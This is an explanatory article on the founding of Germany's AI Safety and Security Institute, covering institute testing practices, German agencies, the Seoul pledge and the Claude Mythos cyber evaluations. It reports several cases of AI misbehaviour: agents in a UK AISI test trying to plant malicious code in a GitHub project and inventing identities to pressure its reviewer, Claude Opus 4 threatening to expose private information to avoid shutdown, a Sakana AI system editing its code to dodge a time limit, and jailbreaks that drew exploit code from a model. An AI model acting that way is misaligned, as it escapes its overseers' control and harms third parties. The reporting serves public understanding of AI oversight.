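# Germany's AI Safety and Security Institute

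## What AI safety institutes do, and the German authorities involved

Germany's AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI, officially AISI Deutschland) is a state body set up to test advanced AI models and advise the federal government on their risks. The National Security Council, a cabinet committee under the chancellor, decided to found it on 8 June 2026, and the government announced its start in Berlin on 31 August 2026. It cannot issue orders, bans or fines. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a virtual institution for now, a "nucleus" of capacity that two older agencies already had.

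### How such an institute works

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models and reports its findings to its government. Some have "security" in their name instead of "safety". They focus on frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. Private companies build most of these models, so a government without its own testers has to rely largely on what developers or other governments choose to tell it.

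To test a model before publication, an AI safety institute first needs the developer's permission, known as pre-release access. It also wants to test with some of the model's protections switched off. If a model refuses to write attack code, the testers learn that the refusal works, but not how good the code would be if somebody got around it. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes the usual test environment as deliberately permissive, with reduced safeguards, tools for the model to use and often an open internet connection.

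Testers then measure dangerous capabilities. They give the model tasks under controlled conditions and aim for results that another team could reproduce, since a government may base decisions on them. Which capabilities count as dangerous is partly a political choice. *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)*, a position paper from Germany's digital industry association Bitkom, lists offensive cyber skills, help with weapons of mass destruction, mass manipulation and loss of control, which is the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and nobody can stop or correct it.

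Testing a model's safeguards is separate from testing its capabilities. Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to prevent misuse, such as trained refusals, filters and monitoring. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to trick the model into giving help it should refuse. A government needs the results of both kinds of test, because a model with dangerous capabilities can still be hard to misuse, and a weaker model with poor safeguards may be the more urgent problem. Bitkom also wants the German institute to develop better safeguards itself.

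The last step is reporting to government. Bitkom envisions regular assessments for the chancellery, the National Security Council and the ministries for digital affairs, the interior and defence. These are meant to give early warning, and nobody expects such an institute to stop an attack in progress.

### Why most of them advise and do not regulate

Almost everything in this sequence depends on the developer's cooperation, which is the usual argument for an institute without powers. Fox and Leicht (2025), in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, argue that a purely advisory body can more easily win the trust of AI companies. A company that gives an unreleased model to an authority with the power to fine it may be handing over evidence against itself. Pralle and colleagues think that even doubt about an institute's future does damage, because developers want to know whether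 their scientific partner might later become a regulator. Bitkom agrees, but its members include nearly all the large international technology firms, so it has its own reasons to prefer an institute without powers.

Under this arrangement, an institute that criticises a company too strongly may not see its next model, as Wählisch points out, and it cannot compel the company to cooperate. Having no powers over companies does not guarantee access either. Pralle and colleagues cite recent reporting that even the British institute, the best established, has struggled to get access to models before release.

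### The British model and the international network

That British institute was the first of its kind. The United Kingdom founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but Bitkom likens it to a technology start-up inside the government, with more than 76 million euros a year in funding and better pay than the civil service. It had over 100 employees in March 2025, according to Fox and Leicht, and over 250 in 2026, according to Bitkom.

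Bitkom explains the British success slightly differently from the argument about trust. In its view, companies let UK AISI see unreleased models because they benefit from its competence. The institute has presented its research at the leading AI conferences and published a study in *Science*. If Bitkom is right, an institute needs expertise as well as an advisory mandate, and a new one with little to teach developers may get little from them. This matters for Germany because its digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, named the British institute as the model for the German one, according to DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026).

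Lists of the other countries with such an institute vary. Wählisch lists the United States, Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore, plus the European Union. Bitkom leaves out India and Kenya and adds China. The bodies also differ widely in what they do, and a change of government can alter them. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave more weight to national security, innovation and American competitiveness.

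Many of the institutes work together in an international network, which first met as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members cooperate on research and on managing risks that cross borders. Bitkom wants the German institute to join the testing work that the British and American institutes have already begun, and to help write common benchmarks and standards. A country without an institute will find the network hard to use, because partners abroad will want to know that someone in its government can judge what they send. Fox and Leicht wrote that in March 2025 Germany and Italy were the only signatories of a 2024 declaration in favour of such institutes that were still outside the network. Germany had at best an indirect link through the European Commission's AI Office, which is a slightly awkward member because it is a regulator. Germany's cybersecurity authority did,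 however, take part in an international meeting on AI safety standards in Seoul in December 2025.

### Security and safety

German uses one word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security, and the institute's official name includes both terms. In the German division of work, security means protection against attack and misuse, while safety means protection against harm from the model's own behaviour.

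A criminal who uses a model to find vulnerabilities in a bank's software is a security problem, because the danger comes from the user and the model is doing what it was asked to do. Fear of such attacks, prompted by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, brought the subject to a wider German public in 2026.

One example of a safety problem is an incident at UK AISI in July 2026, which Wählisch recounts. During a test, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with software tools) took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub and invented several identities to pressure the person who had to approve the code. UK AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored what it did. The institute's own staff discovered the incident and made it public.

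The same incident also shows that safety and security are hard to separate in practice. The harm came from the model's own conduct, which makes it a matter of safety, but that conduct was an attempted cyberattack. If one agency were responsible for security and another for safety, it would not be obvious which should handle such a case. The agencies' names also do little to clarify the division. UK AISI now has only "security" in its title, yet Pralle and colleagues count loss of control among its subjects.

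The scope of "safety" is even less settled. DPA explained it as making sure that models do not become dangerous for humanity. When the institute opened, Rhein-Zeitung's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) described it much more modestly as how reliably an AI system works. Problems range widely between an unreliable program and a threat to humanity, and an institute with limited staff will have to choose which ones to work on.

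### The German authorities

The National Security Council is the most senior political body involved. The cabinet created it on 27 August 2025 to coordinate matters that cut across internal, external, economic and digital security. Its rules of procedure, in the Bundesregierung's *Einsetzung des Kabinettausschusses Nationaler Sicherheitsrat und Geschäftsordnung des Nationalen Sicherheitsrates* (2025), make the chancellor its chair. The other members are the head of the chancellery and the ministers of finance, the interior, foreign affairs, defence, economic affairs, justice, digital affairs and development. The Council pools the government's information about a threat and agrees on a common assessment. It may also take final decisions, unless the constitution or a federal statute requires a decision by the whole government. It could therefore decide that Germany should have an AI institute,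 but it cannot pass the laws or the budget that a permanent institute may need.

The chair can hold the Council's meetings in secret and classify its decisions up to the highest level. The heads of the federal intelligence services and the Federal Criminal Police Office attend regularly. The heads of the two agencies behind DE-AISI do not attend regularly, but the Council can call in other authorities when a subject requires it. The chair may also admit outside experts, for one meeting or permanently, which would be a simple way to include a future director of DE-AISI.

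The chancellery has a large say in what the Council discusses, though it is not directly in charge of the institute. One of its staff units prepares the meetings, writes the papers with the ministries and proposes the agenda. The head of the chancellery also chairs a committee of state secretaries, the ministries' most senior officials, who go through the Council's business before the meetings.

The Federal Ministry for Digital Affairs and State Modernisation (BMDS), which Wildberger heads, and the Federal Ministry of the Interior (BMI) set up DE-AISI together, according to Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026). Both ministers sit on the National Security Council. Their ministries can draft bills and request funding, which their agencies cannot do themselves.

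The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's cybersecurity authority, handles the security side of the institute. It falls under the BMI and led the government's work on AI security before the Council's decision. The BSI says its teams study particular applications, such as traffic-sign recognition, as well as general methods such as neural networks. It holds annual workshops on auditing AI systems with the association of Germany's TÜV inspection companies and a Fraunhofer research institute. This experience is useful, but checking a traffic-sign reader is quite different from testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. As well as advising, the BSI has its own enforcement powers in information security.

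The Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur, or BNetzA), which regulates electricity, gas, telecommunications, post and railways, covers safety. Since 29 July 2026 it has also been the central German authority for the EU AI Act, under a new law called the KI-MIG. According to its announcement that day (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026), it supervises AI in radio equipment and certain systems in sensitive areas such as the management of workers, critical infrastructure and education. Within its own field it also enforces the Act's transparency rules and bans on certain practices, and it receives complaints from the public. Other regulators remain responsible for their existing sectors, with the financial supervisor BaFin covering finance and the media authorities of the federal states covering media, and the BNetzA coordinates their work. The BNetzA also has an advice desk for companies and plans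 a "regulatory sandbox" where smaller firms can try out AI systems under supervision.

DE-AISI has no powers of its own, but it draws its initial capacity from two agencies that do. Pralle and colleagues expect this to make some developers hesitate to share confidential information. The BSI has said expressly that the institute will not regulate or supervise the market, but this statement alone does not prevent information that companies give DE-AISI from reaching the enforcement side of either agency.

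### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024, applies in stages and sets stricter rules where the risk is greater. The AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different tasks. National market surveillance authorities supervise AI systems on the market. If a German software firm builds a program for assessing employees on top of another company's general-purpose model, the AI Office supervises the model and the BNetzA normally supervises the program. Neither authority has the job that Germany has given DE-AISI. National security remains with the member states, and Fox and Leicht note that the AI Office has no mandate for it. The Act has a "systemic risk" category for the most powerful models, but Pralle and colleagues point out that it defines this risk by the effect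 on the Union's market as a whole, so a danger to Germany in particular may not qualify.

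## May 2024 to February 2026: a pledge in Seoul and the first German proposals

Germany endorsed the idea of AI safety institutes two years before it decided to found one. In May 2024 Britain and South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit, which followed a first summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. There Germany and the European Union signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, along with Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

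### What Germany endorsed in Seoul

In the statement, the signatories praise efforts to create or expand government-backed institutions, such as AI safety institutes, that research AI safety, test models or write guidance. They also intend to make their testing methods more compatible. Governments might exchange information about what particular models can do, track incidents, build tests and data sets together or share technical resources. The statement ends with a "shared ambition" to develop an international network.

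The statement does not oblige its signatories to found an institute. They only affirm, commend, acknowledge and declare intentions. The practical steps "may include" the ones above, several of which are qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The statement sets no deadline and mentions no money. It is an annex to the broader Seoul Declaration, which is even less specific. In the declaration, leaders at the AI Seoul Summit (2024) support "existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand institutes, research programmes "and/or other relevant institutions including supervisory bodies". A country could therefore say it was doing its part if it had a research programme and a regulator but no institute.

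People who wanted a German institute read more into the Seoul pledge. Fox and Leicht wrote in March 2025 that Germany had recommended that states found their own institutes, which goes further than the text. Bitkom stays closer to the wording, saying that Germany declared its support for building or expanding such bodies and that in June 2026 the government was only then planning to keep its word. Pralle and colleagues also treat the 2026 decision as carrying out the Seoul commitment.

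The federal government interpreted the Seoul outcome more loosely. In a written answer to parliament in July 2025, the Bundesregierung (2025) described it as an intention to cooperate on safety research in a network that could include research programmes and supervisory authorities as well as institutes. It also pointed out that declarations from the AI summits are not legally binding, although their contents can later become part of binding law, as some OECD principles on AI had. On the text alone, the government has the better case, but it left out the passage its critics kept quoting, in which Germany supports the creation of institutes.

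### The network starts without Germany

On the day of the agreement, the UK Government presented the planned network as a link between publicly backed institutions similar to its own. Technical experts from nine countries and the European Union held their first meeting in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Eight of the ten countries that had signed in Seoul took part, as did Kenya, which had not signed. The other two signatories, Germany and Italy, were absent. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, both had been potential members when the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the network in Seoul. Fox and Leicht write that Germany's absence went against the original plans.

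Germany's lack of an institute may not fully explain why it stayed outside the network. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes its members as AI safety institutes "and government mandated offices" that work on safety and evaluation. France was a member from the start, although it announced its own institute only in February 2025. An existing office with a suitable mandate was apparently enough, and Germany had at least one candidate, the BSI. Neither the government's answer nor Fox and Leicht's article explains why Germany did not send it.

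German researchers were also working with the same people abroad. The federal government had appointed Antonio Krüger, head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), as its representative for the International AI Safety Report, the scientific assessment that the Seoul signatories wanted to use as a shared basis. DFKI's *AI Safety Report erscheint als Auftakt zum AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) states that 96 experts worked on the January 2025 edition.

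The German Aerospace Center (DLR) had an Institute for AI Safety and Security, whose name is easily confused with DE-AISI's. DLR's *Overcoming borders for safe AI* (2025) reports that the institute's staff travelled to Tokyo in October 2025 to plan joint projects with Japan's AI safety institute, after two Japanese visits to Germany. They wanted to connect a DLR toolkit for checking data quality with the Japanese institute's evaluation tools. This work is useful for making AI systems trustworthy, but it did not give the government its own testers for frontier models.

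### The Kira proposal

Fox and Leicht work at the Kira Center, a think tank on AI risks. Their article appeared in the trade newsletter *Tagesspiegel Background* on 17 March 2025, three weeks after a federal election, and they addressed it to the next government. Kira sent it the same day to the chancellery, the Foreign Office and the ministries then responsible for digital affairs and the economy. The parliamentary lobby register lists these recipients under Kira's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The interior ministry is not among them, although the BSI belongs to it.

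Fox and Leicht proposed an institute with at most three tasks. It would spot new AI trends early and work out what they mean for politics, advise the federal government on AI and national security, and do technical research on AI-enabled threats to national security. It would not study AI's effects on society in general or write new rules alongside the AI Act. It would contribute technical research to safety standards, but existing bodies would continue to set them. Market supervision would stay with the BNetzA.

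Fox and Leicht argued that this narrow focus would keep the institute able to act. (The scope of the mandate became a separate dispute in June 2026.) They proposed a GmbH, a limited liability company, wholly owned by the federal government, rather than an ordinary authority or a university institute, because they thought it could hire and react faster.

Fox and Leicht spend much of the article answering the objection that Germany could simply use what its allies find out. They argue that the United States and China both expect AI to become central to the economy within a few years, that both see it as a military danger in a rival's hands, and that Germany matters little in either country's plans. They cite a report from the Hoover Institution, an influential conservative think tank in the United States, which proposes an American-led coalition with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand,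 but not Germany. If a British or American institute discovered something alarming about a model, Germany would have to hope that the finding arrived in time. Fox and Leicht especially doubt that it would if the finding touched the partner's own national interests.

This is a forecast, and the evidence for it in March 2025 was thin. Fox and Leicht name no case in which an ally had kept such a finding from Germany, and a think tank's proposal is not American policy. Still, even an ally acting in good faith could be slow to share a warning, and a warning about a model's hacking skills loses most of its value if it comes a few weeks late. A German institute would not have ended the dependence, because it would have needed access from companies that are mostly American. It would have given Germany a second way to learn about a model, which is useful but less than the sovereignty Fox and Leicht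 hoped for.

Their case against relying on the European AI Office is stronger. The Office has no mandate for national security because of how the EU divides its powers, and better staff or more goodwill in Brussels would not change that.

Fox and Leicht also cite a recent open letter in which well-known AI researchers in Germany called for an institute. According to their summary, the researchers saw a "second wave" of institutes forming abroad while Germany still lacked a joint and coordinated approach. Fox and Leicht themselves were mainly concerned about the lack of expertise inside the government. A later proposal from German academics also took up the issue of coordination.

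### What the government told parliament in July 2025

The new government took office in May 2025 and created the digital ministry, the BMDS. Two months later the ministry had to answer 30 questions about AI systems that act on their own from the parliamentary group of the AfD, an opposition party. The AfD had two cases in mind. In one, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 had threatened during a test to reveal private information about a fictional employee to prevent its own shutdown. The AfD said such self-protective behaviour occurred in 84 per cent of test scenarios. In the other, a research system from the Japanese company Sakana AI had changed its own code to get around a time limit.

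When asked what it knew about the Claude tests, the government said it had no further information. It said it generally drew on various sources about the abilities and risks of general-purpose models, but named only the International AI Safety Report. The edition it referred to had appeared in January, four months before the press report on Claude that the AfD cited, so it could not have covered the tests. The government mentioned nobody of its own whom it could ask.

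The Bundesregierung referred to the AI Act in all its answers on regulation, including its answer to the AfD's question about a moratorium on self-modifying AI. It planned no additional national rules for AI models. The AI Office was responsible for supervising general-purpose models, watching for unforeseen risks from them and reporting these risks to the member states. Under the Act, general-purpose models need no approval before release. Providers only have to notify the Commission if a model carries systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training used more than a certain amount of computing power. The government added that the European code of practice provides for external evaluations of these models.

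The AfD came close to asking about an AI safety institute when it asked whether Germany would set up a central body to test and monitor self-modifying AI systems. The government referred to the market surveillance authorities, which a German implementing law would name, and said that the ministries were still discussing the draft. This answer covers the supervision of products on the market, not the testing of frontier models for national security. Nobody had asked about an AI safety institute by name, so the reply was not a refusal to create one, but it does suggest that the government was not yet considering one or did not want to say so.

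However, the government did want to strengthen the BSI. It argued that the agency needed new powers to monitor the cybersecurity of AI systems effectively and said it was considering a change to the law. The change would have added to the BSI's role as a supervisor, which Fox and Leicht had not asked for.

The government reported funding of about 9.4 million euros in 2023 and 7.9 million in 2024 for interdisciplinary projects on safe and ethically responsible AI. Another 50 million a year went to five university AI centres, which do some research of this kind among many other things. The government gave no figures for AI safety research in 2025 and 2026 because both budgets were still unfinished.

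### A roof over existing institutions

Pralle and colleagues mention a group of researchers who proposed a broader design for a German institute in October 2025. This is probably DAISI, short for German AI Safety Institute, which *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* describes. That text comes from CERTAIN, a research centre for trustworthy AI. DAISI's seven authors are Kevin Baum, Kristian Kersting and Patrick Schramowski of DFKI; Franziska Boenisch and Adam Dziedzic of CISPA, a national research centre for information security; Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute; and Markus Langer of the University of Freiburg. Baum also sits on CERTAIN's executive board.

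Baum's main concern is fragmentation. Germany already has research centres and authorities that deal with parts of AI safety, and adding another centre could make the situation worse. Baum says the new structure must be "a roof with interfaces" to frontier labs, German industry, science, technical standards bodies, the BSI, the BNetzA, politics and administration. If a university group found a way around a model's safeguards, for example, the institute could pass the finding to the developer, the BSI and a standards committee, so the group would not need its own contacts in each place. The proposal is for an institute that enables the use of AI and does not slow it down.

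The range of tasks seems to have been wide. Wählisch reports that DFKI researchers also want the institute to deal with privacy, ethics and human oversight, and with AI in employment, healthcare, public services and policing. Wählisch does not name DAISI, but the researchers' affiliation and the breadth of the tasks fit that proposal. Kira had wanted to exclude most of these subjects.

France shows that an umbrella organisation can work as a starting point. Its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security is not a separate legal entity, as Wählisch explains, and brings together four existing organisations with expertise in cybersecurity, digital research, technical testing and regulation. This arrangement is quick to set up because the staff are already there, but the members keep their own employers and priorities, and it does not by itself bring in anyone who has tested a frontier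 model. Five of the proposal's seven authors work at DFKI or CISPA, which would be obvious candidates for membership. This does not make the idea wrong, but Kira's plan for a separate company would have given these centres a smaller role.

### Why two years passed without an institute

The reasons for the delay are partly guesswork, but domestic politics must have played some role. The governing coalition broke up in November 2024, about two weeks before the network met in San Francisco. Germany voted in February 2025, and the new government then had to build a digital ministry and pass a late budget. A government in that position is unlikely to found an institution that it doesn't have to. But the old coalition could have begun in the half year between Seoul and its collapse, and its successor was well established by the autumn of 2025.

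The government's trust in European law is probably a better explanation. If the AI Office supervises the models and reports new risks to the member states, a German institute can seem redundant, and the government's July 2025 answer suggests it thought so. The government was also still working on Germany's implementing law for the AI Act, and that law took effect only in July 2026. But France is subject to the same Act and founded an institute, so European law did not prevent Germany from doing the same.

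Fox and Leicht offer a more political explanation. They complain that German politicians called AI a "key technology" and wrote AI strategies, but did not treat it as a matter of national security. The government's 2025 answer partly supports their explanation. In it, the government discussed cybersecurity and crime at some length, but treated the models themselves almost entirely as a matter of EU product regulation, and on that view the existing authorities were enough.

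In February 2026 the demand came from the government's own representative in the international process. The second International AI Safety Report, which involved more than 100 experts, appeared that month. Germans had again done much of the work. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs tragen bei zum International AI Safety Report 2026* names the institute's researcher Maksym Andriushchenko as one of three chapter leads, responsible for the chapters on what AI can do now and may do in future. According to DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026), the experts found that AI agents were becoming more autonomous and that attackers were using AI more often, though not yet for fully autonomous cyberattacks. They also considered it a legitimate concern that expert-level answers from AI could help someone develop biological or chemical weapons.

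On the day the report was published, Krüger, who sat on its advisory panel for Germany, called for a German AI safety institute. Krüger wanted the institute to follow the development of AI and its risks and "continuously" advise the federal government, which an annual report cannot do. Krüger said other major AI nations were a step ahead. Krüger, who heads a research centre, also called for more investment in AI infrastructure and research, and compared the missing protection against serious damage to an airbag that nobody had yet built.

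## Spring 2026: Claude Mythos and Germany's lack of access

On 7 April 2026, two months after Krüger's appeal, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to sell. It was a general-purpose model like the company's earlier ones, but Anthropic said it was unusually good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the mistakes in software that let an attacker in. The same day, Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said the model could do this work on its own and only the most skilled human security researchers were better at it.

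### Who received the model

A software maker that learns of a vulnerability can write an update to fix it, but a criminal who finds it first can use it to break in. Even after an update is available, computers remain vulnerable until their owners install it. Anthropic therefore wanted to give the software industry time to prepare before models with this ability became common.

In the meantime, Anthropic shared Mythos Preview only with the members of Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work, and offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. The members included Amazon Web Services, other large technology companies and security firms. According to heise online's *Anthropic: AI security model only for the USA?*, there were twelve companies and about 40 further organisations. Anthropic later added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Netzwoche's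 *Anthropic öffnet Mythos für 150 weitere Organisationen* (2026).

Those without access to the model got a 244-page model card, a document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published one for a model it was not selling. Outsiders could not check the card's claims. Anthropic may well have been right to be careful, but a company that calls its own product too dangerous to sell is also advertising it, so an independent test was very valuable.

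Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that even CISA, the main US agency for civilian cyber defence, still did not have the model on 21 April, although some other American agencies were using it. The British government had access through UK AISI.

### The British test

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its results in April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* shows what a state test of a frontier model looks like in practice and how much such a test leaves unanswered.

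The institute has tracked models' cyber skills since 2023. It began with questions in a chat window and has had to keep building harder tests. It used two kinds for Mythos Preview. The first was "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model has to find the weakness in a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Scoring is easy because the model either retrieves the data or doesn't. The tasks range from non-specialist to expert level. Before April 2025 no model could complete an expert-level task. Mythos Preview completed them 73 per cent of the time, averaged over five runs.

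Each of these tasks tests a single skill, whereas a real attack on a company involves dozens of steps across many machines. UK AISI therefore also built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network. A full takeover requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human about 20 hours.

Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, and it did so in three of its ten attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16, also over ten attempts.

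The average shows how far the model usually gets, but the three complete runs matter more to a defender, because an attacker can try again and needs only one success if nobody notices the failures. Those three runs show that the model can succeed, but ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent.

The score also depends on how much computing power the testers pay for. UK AISI let each attempt on the range use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, and the institute expects it would have done better with more tokens. A well-funded attacker might therefore get more out of the model than the testers did.

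Other features of the test made the model look more dangerous than it may be in practice. The simulated network had no active defenders and lacked common protective software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The testers had also given it network access and told it to attack. The AI Security Institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it has network access, but says it cannot tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

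A second range, "Cooling Tower", represents a site with industrial control systems. Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range and failed to complete it. The failure is therefore very weak evidence about the model's skill with industrial systems, such as those in power stations and waterworks.

None of this tested Anthropic's most striking claim, that the model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. UK AISI used targets it had prepared itself and only announced that it would track how well AI finds vulnerabilities in real systems. It did confirm that the model was clearly better than its predecessors at attacking vulnerable systems, which is already useful for a government to know. UK AISI also gave advice that any organisation could follow without access to the model, such as installing security updates promptly, controlling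 who has access to what and keeping proper logs.

The April scores were out of date within about five weeks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which UK AISI tested in May, took over the corporate network in six of ten attempts and completed Cooling Tower in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six network takeovers could be chance. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of progress, because every earlier model had failed to complete it.

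According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, UK AISI also estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber skills were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months. The first rate means nearly a threefold increase in a year and the second nearly a sixfold one, so delayed access to a model loses its value sooner at the second rate. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well above even the faster trend, though the institute could not yet say whether the trend had changed or this was a single jump.

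### Banks and the competition for access

Much of the early debate in Germany was about banks. According to heise online's *Anthropic AI Mythos*, the alarm had started in the United States, where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and central bank head Jerome Powell called the chiefs of the largest banks to an urgent meeting about Mythos. By 16 April, German banks were examining the risks with the authorities, including the Bundesbank (Germany's central bank) and the financial supervisor BaFin. European Central Bank supervisors were also preparing to question banks.

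The Star's *German banks examine risks of Anthropic's Mythos with authorities* (2026) reports that BaFin told financial firms to be ready for vulnerabilities to be discovered "in the near future" and to fix them quickly. The advice was sensible but very general. BaFin could not tell a bank which of its programs were at risk, and a bank outside Project Glasswing could not use Mythos to find out.

Joachim Nagel, the president of the Bundesbank, raised this problem at a conference in Rome on 21 April. Reuters' *German central bank chief calls for wide access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) summarises his demand as access for all institutions, but Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026) quotes his narrower wording, "all relevant institutions". Nagel wanted to prevent misuse and avoid distorting competition. If a large American bank can search its own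 systems with the best tool and a German one cannot, the German bank is less safe and at a commercial disadvantage.

The two aims conflict to some extent, because each additional user increases the risk that the model will leak or be abused. But giving supervised banks access would have been far more limited than a public release, and Anthropic itself later expanded access.

Some German companies found an alternative in May, when OpenAI opened GPT-5.5 to European firms for defensive work. TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5* names Deutsche Telekom and the online broker Scalable Capital among the users and argues, based on UK AISI's tests, that Europeans could now protect themselves as well with GPT-5.5 as with Mythos. That was doubtful by mid-May, when the newer version of Mythos did better than GPT-5.5 in UK AISI's tests. Companies' use of a model to check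 their own software also does not give the government a way to test what the model could do for an attacker.

### What the BSI obtained

The BSI was in touch with Anthropic from the start. Its president, Claudia Plattner, said in April that the agency had not been able to test Mythos but had learned something about how it worked from personal conversations with the developers. The BSI expected the model to have serious consequences for the threat from cyberattacks. According to heise online, Politico asked eight European cybersecurity authorities, and only the BSI was in contact with Anthropic, though this contact did not go beyond talks.

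An agency can learn from talks with developers what kind of attack to expect and how soon. It cannot take its own measurements that way, and it is unlikely to learn of a weakness that the developer has missed. Germany had the developer's account and whatever the British chose to publish, whereas Britain had a success rate and a list of conditions under which it held.

osna.fm's *German Government Warns Over US AI "Mythos" Potential to Skyrocket Cyberattack Risks* cites a *Handelsblatt* newspaper report that the National Security Council had met in secret to discuss Mythos and what would happen if it spread. According to DPA, when Minister Wildberger presented the Council's 8 June decision to found DE-AISI, he gave Mythos as an example of the models that the institute should test quickly.

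A German lobbying paper from June 2026, in the Bundestag lobby register, cites the British results, including the 32-step simulation and the three successes in ten attempts. It then complains that Europe has no access to such models and no reliable picture of their abilities. The complaint about access was fair, but the second goes too far, since the British figures it quotes are a fairly reliable picture of one ability. Germany did lack the chance to choose the tests, for example by trying the model against software that German authorities or hospitals depend on.

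On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic would admit ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, to Project Glasswing. The American government intervened less than two weeks later.

### The American block of 12 to 30 June

On 9 June, the day after the decision in Berlin, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners received it.

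Three days later, on Friday 12 June at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to both models. It was almost midnight in Germany, so German reports date the shutdown to Saturday. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the order as covering every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) adds that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had sent the company a letter requiring a licence to export the models or transfer them within the country. The block applied to foreign governments as well as companies and individuals.

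Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the US government did not publish the order, so its scope is known only from the company and from press reports about the letter.

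Accounts of the reason differ. An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or got around its safeguards, and that the government had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences. Anthropic says the report concerned Fable 5. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Older and weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when Anthropic repeated the exercise.

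If that is right, the jailbreak revealed nothing that attackers could not already get elsewhere, and the block was disproportionate. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government never made its evidence public. The two sides were also already in conflict because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic.

Government testing before the release had not prevented the dispute. UK AISI and the US government had both helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before it came out, and according to Anthropic no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of forbidden abilities. But there was no agreed scale for the severity of narrower jailbreaks. Anthropic afterwards began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would be based on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how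 much work it takes to use and how easily others can find it. An institute that reports jailbreaks to a government will need something similar, or ministers will have to guess how strongly to respond to a finding, including whether it justifies a ban.

The block changed less for the German authorities than the headlines suggested, because the BSI had never had access to Mythos. The immediate losers in Germany were people and companies that had started using Fable 5 a few days earlier. Even if the BSI had persuaded Anthropic to share Mythos 5, the American government could now have forbidden it. The block also put ENISA's promised access in doubt.

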